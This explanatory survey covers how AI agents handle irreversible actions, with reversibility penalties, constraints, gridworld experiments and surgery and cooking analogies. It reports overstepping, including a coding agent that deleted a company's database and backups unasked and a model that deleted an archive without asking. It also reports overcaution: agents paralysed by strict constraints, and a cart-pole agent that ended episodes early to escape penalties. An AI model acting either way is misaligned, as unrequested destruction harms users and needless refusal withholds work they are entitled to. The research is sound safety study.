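# Necessary irreversible actions and the tradeoff between caution and task completion

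## Tasks that cannot be done without an irreversible step

An action is irreversible if no available sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state. Many useful tasks include such an action, which makes it hard to build an artificial agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal) that is both careful and able to finish its work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with two small examples. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette. By default the agent does irreversible damage in both cases, since neither a broken vase nor a broken egg can be put back together. The agent could avoid breaking the vase by taking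 a slightly longer path to B, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs.

Breaking the eggs is a necessary irreversible action because the agent cannot complete the assigned task without it. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require. Krakovna (2018) makes the same distinction in *AI Safety*. The distinction depends on the task, not the object. An egg breaking after it rolls off the counter is a side effect, and so is breaking a fourth egg for a three-egg omelette, even though these eggs break in the same way as the ones in the pan.

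### Cutting, surgery, deletion and payment

In carpentry, too, some irreversible actions are necessary and others are not. Making an 80-centimetre shelf from a two-metre board requires sawing the board, which cannot be undone. If the saw also cuts into the workbench, that cut is just as permanent, but making the shelf did not require it.

Surgeons in the United States perform keyhole gallbladder removal, or laparoscopic cholecystectomy, about 750,000 times a year. To take the gallbladder out, they must clip and divide the cystic duct and the cystic artery, which connect it to the bile system and the blood supply. Yin, Ban and colleagues (2024) class this clipping as irreversible in *Hypergraph-Transformer (HGT) for Interactive Event Prediction in Laparoscopic and Robotic Surgery*. They write that the common mistake is to clip or injure the nearby common bile duct, which carries bile to the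 gut. *Exploring the Advantages and Techniques of Intraoperative Transcholecystic Methylene Blue Injection* attributes most of these injuries to surgeons misreading the anatomy. The injury can cause bile leakage and infection. *Comparative Evaluation of Standard Cholangiography, Intravenous, and Intracholecystic Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography* cites injury rates of up to 0.6% for keyhole operations, compared with about 0.1% in the era of open surgery.

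Before clipping anything, surgeons use a check called the critical view of safety to make sure that they clip and cut the right structure. The operation still requires the cut, even with this check. Machines already face the same step. Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University told Science Friday that his group's surgical robot concentrated on this clipping and cutting.

A task may consist entirely of deleting data. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus but should not delete other files along the way. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, describes a needless deletion that made the news in April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the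 problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the company's production database and its backups.

Some commands combine reversible and irreversible steps. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents know when not to act, includes an instruction that starts with archiving a single file and escalates to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out the instruction and deleted the archive it had just made. Read literally, the instruction covered the archive, but the user may not have wanted it deleted, and *AgentAbstain* counts the model's failure to ask as an error.

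Payment is the mildest of these cases because money can be refunded. An agent has to pay the fare to book a train ticket, whereas paying the same invoice twice serves no purpose. Either way, a refund depends on someone else's cooperation, so Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, separate restoring a state from compensating for its loss. The sums can be large. In another *AgentAbstain* case, models tried to make a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account balance was too low, a pattern the paper calls "accidental safety".

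### States, policies and rewards

Much of the research on this problem uses reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes the state, which is the current condition of its surroundings, such as where the agent stands and whether a vase is whole. It takes an action, the surroundings pass into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer assigns to what just happened. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

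The reward is the agent's only source of information about what people want. If the designer rewards reaching B and deducts a little for every step, a policy that goes straight through the vase scores higher than one that goes around it, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase.

Researchers often study such behaviour in a gridworld, a small simulated grid of squares that isolates one behaviour of a learning agent at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a widely used set built at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The grids are at most ten squares by ten, and the agent moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. In several of them, reaching a goal square earns 50 points and ends the episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Each step subtracts one point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

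Each board also has a performance function, a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures how well it did by the designers' real standards, including safety. Leike and colleagues point out that this score counts inaction against the agent, so one that does nothing, and therefore does no harm, may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. They treat these simple worlds as a minimum check, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten board is unlikely to behave well in a harder environment.

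### What reversibility means

Reversibility is the probability of getting back to the earlier state under the best available policy. Krakovna and colleagues write the general quantity, the reachability of a state y from a state x, as

R(x; y) = max P(N < ∞)

where N is the number of steps that a policy needs to get from x to y, and the maximum runs over all policies. To judge an action, take x as the state after it and y as the state before it. A step to the left in an empty room has reversibility 1, because the agent can step back. Breaking a vase has reversibility 0. So does pushing a box into a corner, if the agent can push but not pull. Where luck plays a part the value lies in between: if the best recovery procedure works nine times in ten, the action has reversibility 0.9.

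Krakovna and colleagues also use a discounted version of reachability, in which each step needed to return to a state slightly lowers that state's reachability. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away counts as about 0.90 reachable. A slow return therefore counts as a partial loss, and even an action that the agent can certainly undo carries a small penalty.

In the definition, "best available policy" refers to what the agent could do, so an agent that could walk back but never bothers to has still not done anything irreversible. Irreversibility also depends on whose actions count as available. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible for the coding agent, which had destroyed the database together with the backups within its reach. But the company's hosting provider, Railway, kept separate disaster backups offsite and restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to the founder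 (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The same act is harder to undo when nobody else has stored a copy. In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* from a production server, and the backup system had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The crew had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

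Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration after a software agent's action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party on whose authority the agent acts must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition even though the data was recovered, because the customer needed Railway's help.

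Outside a toy world, nobody can compute the probability exactly, so designers estimate it. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a model to put events from an agent's experience in chronological order. If whole eggs always come before broken ones, an irreversible step probably lies between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the chance of returning within a fixed number of steps. *POLAR* (2026) extends this graded approach to language-model agents that operate software tools, and derives its score from a structured description of how operations relate.

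### Why designers made a safety rule of it

Reversibility is attractive because it doesn't require a list of everything valuable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can subtract points for knocking over the vase. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer may not be able to foresee and penalize every such disruption. Leike and colleagues call trying to write down all the constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

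A reversibility rule replaces the list with one test. The test rules out the broken vase, the shorted socket and the deleted database without the designer having to anticipate any of them. It depends on how the environment works, which an agent can learn by acting in it, rather than on what people care about, which it mostly cannot learn that way. The test also carries over from task to task. Amodei and colleagues observe that knocking over furniture is probably bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning, so it seems worth addressing side effects in general.

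Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing arrangement of a room or an office may already reflect what people want. If so, an agent that is unsure of those preferences has another reason to prefer actions it can undo, since a person can then still correct its mistakes.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) compares an ordinary agent, which breaks the vase, with one that earns extra reward for keeping its starting state reachable, which leaves the vase intact. The rule works here because the agent can reach its goal without any irreversible action, so caution barely interferes with the task. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and a test of reversibility alone doesn't distinguish the eggs from the vase.

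### Constraints and penalties

Designers can build reversibility into an agent as a constraint or as a penalty, and the choice determines whether the agent can make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A reversibility constraint forbids any action judged irreversible, whatever the reward. If the agent relies on estimates of reversibility, the designer sets a threshold and the system blocks every action that scores below it. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent forbidden from ever making its starting state unreachable could not make the omelette, however high the reward.

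A reversibility penalty leaves the action open and charges for it. At each step the agent receives

r − β·d

in place of the plain task reward r. Here d measures how far the new state departs from a baseline, the state with which the designer compares the agent's effects. The baseline may be the starting state, or the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing. The penalty weight β sets how much the departure counts against the reward. The simplest choice for d is 1 − R, which is 0 while a return to the baseline is certain and 1 once it is impossible; relative reachability, a finer measure, averages the loss over all the states that the agent could otherwise have reached. *Learning to Undo* uses the same form, with the letter λ for the weight.

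A single penalty can deter the agent from breaking the vase without stopping it from making the omelette, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that completing either task earns 50 points, each step loses one, and breaking something subtracts β once, when it breaks. The path through the vase takes six steps and earns 44 − β, while the detour takes eight and earns 42, so the agent goes round the vase if β is above 2. Making the omelette takes ten steps and earns 40 − β, while declining to cook earns zero, so the agent cooks if β is below 40. Any β between 2 and 40 gives the behaviour the designer wants. The range is this wide only because breaking the vase saves just two steps while the omelette is worth 50 points.

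*There Is No Turning Back* tries one method that penalises irreversible actions and another that blocks them outright. The second is a constraint, which amounts to a penalty of infinite weight. Both methods can fail on a task like making an omelette. The agent can be paralysed by a constraint and never finish the job. A penalty can also saturate, meaning that breaking the first egg incurs the full penalty and further damage adds nothing to it.

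There are five competing views on what an agent should do when its task requires an irreversible step. The first is that it should refuse and leave the task unfinished. The second is that it should go ahead if the task is worth more than the damage. The third is that the steps the task needs should be exempt, for instance through a whitelist of changes the agent may make without penalty or permission. The fourth is that a person should decide, with an approval gate that holds each such step until someone allows it. The fifth is that the agent should make the step recoverable before acting, for example by saving a copy.

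## How rules against irreversible actions fail on these tasks

A penalty weight between 2 and 40 made the agent spare the vase and still cook the omelette, but only because the vase and the omelette belonged to separate tasks. Most real jobs combine the two. A cook, for example, has to break eggs in a room full of things that should stay intact. A constraint or a very heavy penalty would keep the agent from breaking any eggs. A lighter all-or-nothing penalty would apply in full once the first egg broke, so it would no longer deter the agent from breaking anything else in the room.

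### A kitchen with a vase in it

This example, with invented numbers, shows why adjusting the penalty weight doesn't help. The vase now stands between the counter and the stove, so the agent passes it after breaking the eggs. The agent gets 50 points for making the omelette and loses 2 for the extra steps if it walks round the vase. It loses β points if it makes any irreversible change, but only once, however many things it breaks.

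| What the agent does | Score | β = 10 | β = 49 | β = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks and spares the vase | 48 − β | 38 | −1 | −12 |
| Cooks and breaks the vase | 50 − β | 40 | 1 | −10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent scores highest by cooking carelessly when β is below 50 and by doing nothing when β is above 50. Careful cooking never scores highest, because careful and careless cooking both lose β points for breaking the eggs, and subtracting the same number from two scores cannot change their order. Raising β to protect the vase therefore doesn't change the agent's behaviour until β passes 50, when the agent stops making the omelette.

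This calculation depends on applying the penalty only once. Krakovna and colleagues' formula applies it at every step while the agent's state differs from the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty begins with the first broken egg and continues until the episode ends. Before that egg breaks, the agent has a reason to spare the vase, because breaking it would start the penalty early. Afterwards, the agent has a reason to hurry, because the two steps around the vase lower its return by 2 + 2β instead of 2. A heavier penalty therefore gives it more reason to break the vase.

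Penalizing each act separately works better. *Learning to Undo* does this by giving every action a penalty equal to the penalty weight, β, times one minus the estimated chance of undoing that action. With three eggs, the careful cook scores 48 − 3β and the careless cook 50 − 4β, so any β between 2 and 16 produces careful cooking. But with n eggs the upper limit is 48/n, which falls to 2 at 24 eggs. The cook is then careless if β is below 2 and doesn't cook at all if it is above 2. A long job with many necessary cuts or deletions therefore runs into the original problem again, unless its reward grows with the number of cuts. Penalizing each act also ignores how much the act destroys. An agent that knocks over a shelf holding a hundred vases gets the same penalty as one that knocks over a single vase.

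### A learned rule that blocks actions

Outside the invented kitchen example, the agent also has to estimate which actions are irreversible, and a wrong estimate can stop it from acting even when the task requires no damage. The experiments in *There Is No Turning Back*, by a team from Inria, the University of Lille and Google Research, show this clearly.

For its blocking experiments, the team trained its chronological model on recordings of an agent acting at random. The agent crosses any two squares of an empty floor in either order, so the model's prediction of which came first settles near 0.5. A second network learns to make a similar estimate before the agent acts. Given the current observation and a candidate action, it outputs the probability that the current situation would occur after the one the action leads to. An action that the recorded agent regularly reversed scores about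 0.5, and one that it never reversed scores about 0.

Under the rejection rule, the agent's policy proposes an action, and the system discards it if this score is below the threshold. The system then draws another action from the policy, and repeats this until one passes. This sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and scales up the probabilities of the others so that they sum to one. If every available action scores below the threshold, the agent has no permitted move.

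With a perfect estimate of reversibility, breaking an egg scores 0, so any threshold above 0 would prevent the agent from making the omelette, though it could still walk around the kitchen. Lowering the threshold to 0 would permit breaking the eggs, but breaking the vase also scores 0, so no threshold can allow one and forbid the other.

### The Turf experiment

The team tested the rule in Turf, a gridworld consisting of a ten-by-ten lawn crossed by a stone path. The agent earns one point for reaching a goal square and no other reward, and an episode lasts at most 120 steps. Stepping on a grass square permanently spoils it and turns it brown, but walking on the path does no harm.

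With the threshold at 0.2, the agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly than an unrestrained agent. The team then tested other thresholds, averaging ten runs at each. Lower thresholds gave faster learning, but below 0.2 the agent spoiled some grass. Above 0.4 it could not reach the goal. The team explains that the rule could then reject every action leading there. The best thresholds were between 0.2 and 0.3.

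Unlike the omelette, Turf does not force the agent to choose between caution and success, because the stone path leads to the goal without harming anything. The agent was paralyzed because the estimate gave harmless steps too low a score.

A likely cause is the random agent that supplied the data. An agent can always step back along the path, but the learned score reflects what the recorded agent did, so a safe path can look hard to reverse. The team proves that the score, if estimated perfectly, is at least half the probability that the recorded agent would return to where it was. An agent that picks among four directions at random steps straight back a quarter of the time, which guarantees only that the score is at least 0.125. The agent may return later by a longer route, but if it steps on the grass first, a square turns brown and the board never looks the same again.

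For a new environment, the team advises starting with a threshold of 0.5 and lowering it until the agent behaves as desired. This assumes that a workable setting exists, and that somebody can watch the agent fail while looking for it. The setting also doesn't transfer well. In another experiment, the team put a randomly acting agent on a six-by-eight grid beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes pushed it towards the edge, and gave it one point for each step it survived, up to 250. Without wind, a threshold of 0.1 was enough for the full 250. When the wind pushed the agent 40% of the time, the same threshold raised its average score only from 10.4 to 12.5, and the agent needed a threshold of 0.4 to reach 250. That is higher than the best range in Turf, but the extra caution didn't lower the cliff agent's score because it only had to survive, not reach a destination.

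The same team's penalty method can also keep an agent from doing its task. In one experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its only reward signal was a penalty for transitions that looked irreversible. The team noticed informally that if the method penalised transitions too readily, the agent could learn to end the episode as soon as possible to avoid further penalties. An episode ends early when the pole tips too far or the cart runs too far to one side, so the agent was causing the failure that the penalties were meant to prevent.

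### Over-cautious agents since 2025

Since those experiments in 2021, researchers have reported similar behaviour under tight limits in constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separately counted cost under a limit. The costs are things like collisions or energy, and most are reversible.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest parallel to Turf. An agent had to cross a maze by one of two routes. The short route carried a penalty of 2, or 20 if a guard was there, and the long route always carried a penalty of 4. The agent had to keep its penalty within 5 even in the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long route was allowed. An existing risk-averse method could get stuck and take neither route. It found the long route in only 60% of training runs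 when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% when the guard appeared 10% of the time.

McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to timid exploration, in which the agent overestimated the cost of the long route and never tried it enough to correct the estimate. They made the agent favour actions during training whose costs were uncertain and might turn out to be low. Under the same limit, the success rates rose to 100% and 80%. Better information can cure this kind of paralysis because it reveals a harmless route, but it would not help the cook, who already knows that breaking the eggs can't be undone.

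A limit can also be too tight for the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results for four methods trained under the same cost limit of 20 on six simulated tasks. In a navigation task called Goal, three of the four earned returns of about 23 or 24. In Push, where the agent has to move an object, none earned more than 1.90, and in Button none earned more than 2.62. Even the benchmark method, which used the true costs, did no better. The paper therefore recommends setting the limit separately for each task. That is reasonable in simulation, but a rule is less appealing if it has to be reset for each task.

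Strict cost limits can fail in a similar way on tasks where every route has some cost. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and aircraft to reach a target at the lowest possible cost while staying out of unsafe regions. They compared their method with several others, including Sauté and CPPO, which enforce cost limits very strictly. They note that strict enforcement works well when only a few states carry a cost, because the agent can avoid them. When every state carried one, Sauté and CPPO became "overly conservative" and in some cases hardly ever reached the target. The limit was achievable, since Pan and colleagues had set it at the average cost of their own method. Methods that limited only the expected cost did much better than the two strict ones.

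They also varied the success probability that their method required. With no requirement, a simulated hopping robot stayed almost still, incurring very little cost but rarely reaching the target, as in the "does nothing" row of the table for the kitchen task. Requiring a success probability from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate extra cost. Above 0.7, costs rose steeply for little gain. The working range was wide, probably because the cost in this experiment varied by degree. The robot could always reduce it a little by moving more economically, whereas the kitchen agent incurs either the full β or nothing.

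Measuring only safety can hide the fact that an agent is paralysed. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), an unconstrained agent had a cost of about 299 in one simulated task. A constraint-learning method called VICRL cut this by 88%, to about 35, but its reward was −14.12, which means it failed the task. A competing method, SafeQIL, cut the cost by 76%, so VICRL would have ranked first on cost alone.

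### Saturation in the Box gridworld

In Box, one of the gridworlds Leike and colleagues built, every route to the goal requires an irreversible action. A box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where it remains movable.

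Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense. The agent can push the box back after pushing it to the right, but the agent is then on the other side of the box, so the exact starting position never recurs. Pushing the box into the corner permanently rules out far more arrangements than pushing it to the right, because the box can never leave the corner.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports that the direct route earns 45 points of visible reward and the detour 43. The hidden performance function, which reflects the designers' standards, subtracts ten points for the cornered box, so it scores the direct route at 35 and the detour at 43. The visible gap of two points equals the reward lost by sparing the vase, and the same arithmetic applies. A one-time penalty of β for moving the box changes the visible scores to 45 − β and 43 −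 β. The agent therefore prefers the direct route to the detour whatever the value of β. Standing still loses one point a step for 100 steps, for a score of −100, so the agent would prefer it only if β exceeded 145.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this by training an agent with the all-or-nothing penalty 1 − R. They tried three baselines: the starting state, the state if the agent had never acted, and the state if it had skipped only its last action. For each baseline, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best hidden performance after about 10,000 episodes of training.

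The all-or-nothing penalty scored 0 with every baseline, on a scale where 0 means the agent pushed the box into a corner and 1 means it took the detour. An agent with no penalty also scored 0, while penalties that grow with the amount of damage scored close to 1.

No value of β protected the box, even though the researchers chose each weight using the hidden score, which a designer outside the laboratory would not have. Because they searched over β, this result is stronger evidence than a single failed run. The third baseline penalizes the agent again for each irreversible act, as in the version of the kitchen example where careful cooking could score best. That helps when the needless damage is an additional act, like breaking the vase as well as the eggs. But in Box the agent makes one irreversible push on either route, so the penalty is the same for both.

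### Later versions of the Box test

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) used the same board, under the name Sokoban, in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. They trained agents on rules written in a formal logic and compared a yes-or-no version of the rules with a graded one. The yes-or-no version treated a box against a single wall and a box in a corner as the same violation, while the graded version counted the corner as 1 and the single wall as one half.

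In Adalat and Belardinelli's design, an agent that breaks a safety rule receives a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode and loses any other reward it might have earned. The design is meant for violations like a self-driving car running a red light. On a board where, as they acknowledge, the agent has to move the box into a less than ideal position, a rule against that move would penalize the agent for doing what the task requires, and nothing it did afterward could change its reward.

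Agents with the yes-or-no rules settled on a worse policy than agents with the graded rules, as expected from Krakovna and colleagues' result, but the difference was small. Averaged over 500 runs of 2,000 episodes each, agents scored 52.00% on a hidden measure of task completion with the yes-or-no rules, 53.15% with the graded rules and 50.23% with the ordinary reward. These averages include the early episodes, when the agents were still exploring, which may hide part of the gap. The penalty measured contact with walls rather than reachability, so the experiment supports the earlier finding but does not replicate it.

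Capping the penalty for irreversible outcomes also causes problems in planning. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that predict several possible futures for a plan and score each by its estimated time to the goal. Some planners estimate that time with a symmetric distance, which assumes that going back takes as long as getting there. They therefore treat a state with no way back as if they could leave it in the few steps it took to enter. The paper proves that such a planner adds at most 3H to a future's score for entering an irreversible outcome, however long the episode lasts, where H is the length of the plan in blocks of actions. A distance that accounts for the missing way back would add the length of the whole episode. With a symmetric distance, the planner can prefer a short route that risks an irreversible outcome to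 a longer, safe one.

An all-or-nothing signal can still work if it flags only the harmful moves. Gallego tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the Box board. Each model planned its moves, read the results, and wrote rules for the next round. When the models saw only the reward, they mostly pushed the box into the corner, and one adopted the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction." In other runs, they also received a one-bit warning after any step on which the hidden score fell below the visible one. The push into the corner triggered the warning, but the push to the right did not. With the warning, both models typically found the detour by the last of three rounds, although one of the three Claude runs ended with the box in the corner.

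The warning was no more detailed than Krakovna and colleagues' penalty. It worked because it came from the hidden performance function, which already distinguished the harmful push from the harmless one. A designer would need another source for that knowledge. Gallego also tested a less selective signal by adding false warnings on harmless steps. When at least a tenth of the harmless steps triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score on the Box board fell from 43 to 35, the score for pushing the box into the corner.

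## The case for refusing irreversible actions anyway

Supporters of a firm ban on irreversible actions accept that an agent will fail tasks that require them. They argue that an agent still learning how its surroundings work cannot tell which permanent changes are harmless, and that one wrong guess may do harm that cannot be undone. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Many learning methods favour actions with uncertain results, on the assumption that later gains will offset early mistakes. Where errors are permanent, the paper recommends the opposite: "when evidence is insufficient, prefer inaction to risky action."

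The paper models each decision as a choice between abstaining, which always scores 0, and committing, which scores at most 1 but can lose any amount. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an action gains 1 point if it goes well and loses 1,000 if it goes badly. Committing then beats abstaining on average only if the chance of a bad result is below about 0.1%. An agent that could learn this only from trials would need about 3,000 of them without a bad result to be 95% confident that the chance is that low, and each trial would risk losing the 1,000 points.

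An agent that refuses a task can hand it to a person, so the task can still get done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can learn well by asking a mentor for help and applying what it learns to similar situations. The reward the agent misses and the number of times it asks both grow more slowly than the time it spends working, so it needs help less and less often.

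*There Is No Turning Back* also defends a total ban in some settings, because tasks involving human safety may call for "absolute zero tolerance". For such tasks, it recommends its rejection rule over its penalty. If a designer trains the rule on recorded data beforehand, the rule restrains the agent from the agent's first action onward.

### A robot that checks whether it can undo its moves

In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) wanted a robot to avoid harm without being given a list of harms. They suspected that most actions that damage a robot or its surroundings are irreversible. On their account, falling down stairs is bad because the robot does not know how to climb back up.

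The researchers used a Khepera II, a cylindrical robot about 7 cm across with two driven wheels and eight proximity sensors. It could take short or long steps forwards and backwards, and in some runs it could also turn. They told it which move should undo which, such as a step back for a step forward. To test these pairs, the robot recorded its sensor readings, made a move, made the supposed reverse move, and measured how far the new readings differed from the old ones. It then took one random action and began another test.

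Pushing an object fails this test. In the paper's example, the robot's front sensor reads 8 at first. The robot pushes an object 2 units forward and backs up to its starting point, where the sensor now reads 10. To evaluate a new move, the robot looks up the most similar past situation in which it made the same move. If the reverse move didn't restore the readings that time, it predicts a collision.

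Kruusmaa and colleagues compared these predictions with those of an ordinary reinforcement learner that lost 5 points for each collision. They tested the two methods in a rectangular arena and a triangular one only slightly larger than the robot. When the robot moved only back and forth, both methods predicted about 80% of outcomes correctly within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, their accuracy levelled off after about 1,900 to 2,100 steps. The reversibility method learned about as quickly as the ordinary learner, even though it had no built-in definition of a collision and could test a move only on every third step.

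The robot had no destination, and the experiment scored its predictions without blocking any moves, so the results do not show how much a ban on irreversible actions would hinder a working robot. When the wheels caught on the uneven floor during the runs, every action looked perfectly reversible because the robot ended up where it had started, which suggests that a robot could satisfy the ban completely while being unable to move.

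What the ban covers also depends on the robot's skill. Kruusmaa and colleagues note that a robot able to go round the object and push it back could count the push as reversible. The ban therefore covers fewer actions as the robot learns, though some actions, such as breaking an egg, stay irreversible however skilled it becomes.

### Exploring only where a return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the absolute ban with a required probability of return. They consider certainty too strict, because there is nearly always a small chance that an unlucky run of events will break the machine. The designer chooses a safety level, δ, and the agent may explore only in ways that satisfy

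E[P(return to s₀ from S_T)] ≥ δ

where s₀ is the home state, T is the moment when somebody recalls the agent, and S_T is the state it is in at that moment. The average covers both luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. One return plan has to serve for all the surroundings that the agent considers possible. If the way back is through either the left door or the right door, and the wrong door is a trap, knowing that a way back exists is not enough.

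Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel substitute a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The agent first cautiously estimates its chance of getting home from each state. It then plans the route that should reveal the most new ground while keeping the average of those estimates, minus a penalty for uncertainty, at δ or above. After each step, it observes its surroundings and recalculates.

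The first test used a gridworld whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. On one map, a move east had an 80% chance of being reversible, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. An agent with δ set to 1 refused the move, although there was much more to discover in that direction. An agent with a lower δ made the move.

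In the second experiment, a simulated rover moved across a real 2 km by 1 km stretch of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its map.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in map uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Safe exploration impossible |
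| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

The unrestrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the cautious setting of 0.98 more than doubled what the rover learned. This is good evidence that a rule about returning can help with a task. But the rover learned nearly five times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98, and it couldn't explore at all when certainty was required. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later offered similar guarantees with less computation, again with a rover on an unknown map.

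The state in the Mars experiment was only the rover's position, so under the rule, a rover that drilled into a rock and then drove home would have returned to its home state. If the designer added the rock's condition to the state, the rover could no longer drill and still return to its home state.

### Learning to reset the scene

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained agents to return to their starting conditions by alternating between two policies. The forward policy attempts the task and receives the usual reward. The reset policy then tries to restore the starting conditions, and is rewarded for reaching states like those in which attempts begin.

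The reset policy also provides a safety check. During training it learns a Q-value for each action, which estimates the reset reward it can still collect if the agent takes that action. When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the Q-value is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the forward policy proposes an action whose Q-value is below a threshold, Q_min, the system discards the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. The rejection rule tested in Turf instead draws a substitute action and lets the forward policy continue. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent calls for a manual reset.

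Estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, so for most experiments the researchers trained 20 estimators and aborted if any estimate fell below the threshold. All the experiments were simulated. In a small gridworld with trap squares, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

Two harder tasks, with Q-values on a scale from 0 to 100, gave similar results. In one, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal and could knock it out of reach. The method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half the manual resets. Raising the threshold to 80 cut manual resets by 33% and left the reward nearly unchanged. In the other task, a simulated cheetah ran along a 14-metre clifftop. The method needed about a tenth of the manual resets and finished with a substantially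 higher reward, probably because the agent spent less time stranded below the cliff. Even a threshold of 10 avoided 69% of the resets that ordinary training needed.

When the reset policy had one attempt, the puck-pushing agent needed 64% fewer manual resets than with ordinary training. Giving the policy four attempts reduced manual resets by another factor of 2.5, but also lowered the reward by less than 25%.

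Caution did little harm in these tasks, but in a further gridworld test it stopped some agents from solving the task. Agents that aborted when the average or the lowest estimate fell below the threshold could not solve it at high thresholds, and only an agent that waited until every estimate was low explored efficiently. Eysenbach and colleagues also took their medians over only the runs that solved the task. Most experiments had no failed runs, but in the others this would hide any failures caused by excessive caution.

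The method also does not prevent the first accidents, because the agent learns to avoid a dangerous state only after it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. It treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

### Work that a ban rules out

The agents in all these experiments could complete their tasks and still get back. Eysenbach and colleagues explicitly assume that some policy can reset from at least one of the reachable states with the highest reward. One of their gridworlds had two equally rewarding goals, one of which was a trap, and early aborts steered the agent to the other. If the trap had been the only goal, a reset policy that recognized the trap would have stopped the agent from ever succeeding. In *When to Ask for Help*, which deals with robots that request help when stuck, Xie,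 Tajwar and colleagues (2022) assume that the best policy never leaves the states connected to the start. Otherwise, they explain, someone would have to reset the environment after every success.

That assumption does not hold for cooking, carpentry and surgery, which cannot be done successfully without irreversible actions. The main objection to banning such actions is that a ban would rule out the jobs themselves.

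Handing the task back answers the objection only in part. If the person then makes the omelette, the eggs still get broken. The ban has moved the decision to someone with better judgement, which may be worth a lot, but it has also taken up that person's time. Stopping can also be unsafe. *Learning When Not to Learn* gives abstaining a fixed reward of 0, which is reasonable before an operation starts, but a surgical robot that refuses to clip a duct halfway through leaves a patient on the table whom somebody else has to treat. An agent that only refuses will also keep needing to refuse. The same paper proves that if every situation is far from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

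### Lifting the ban after training

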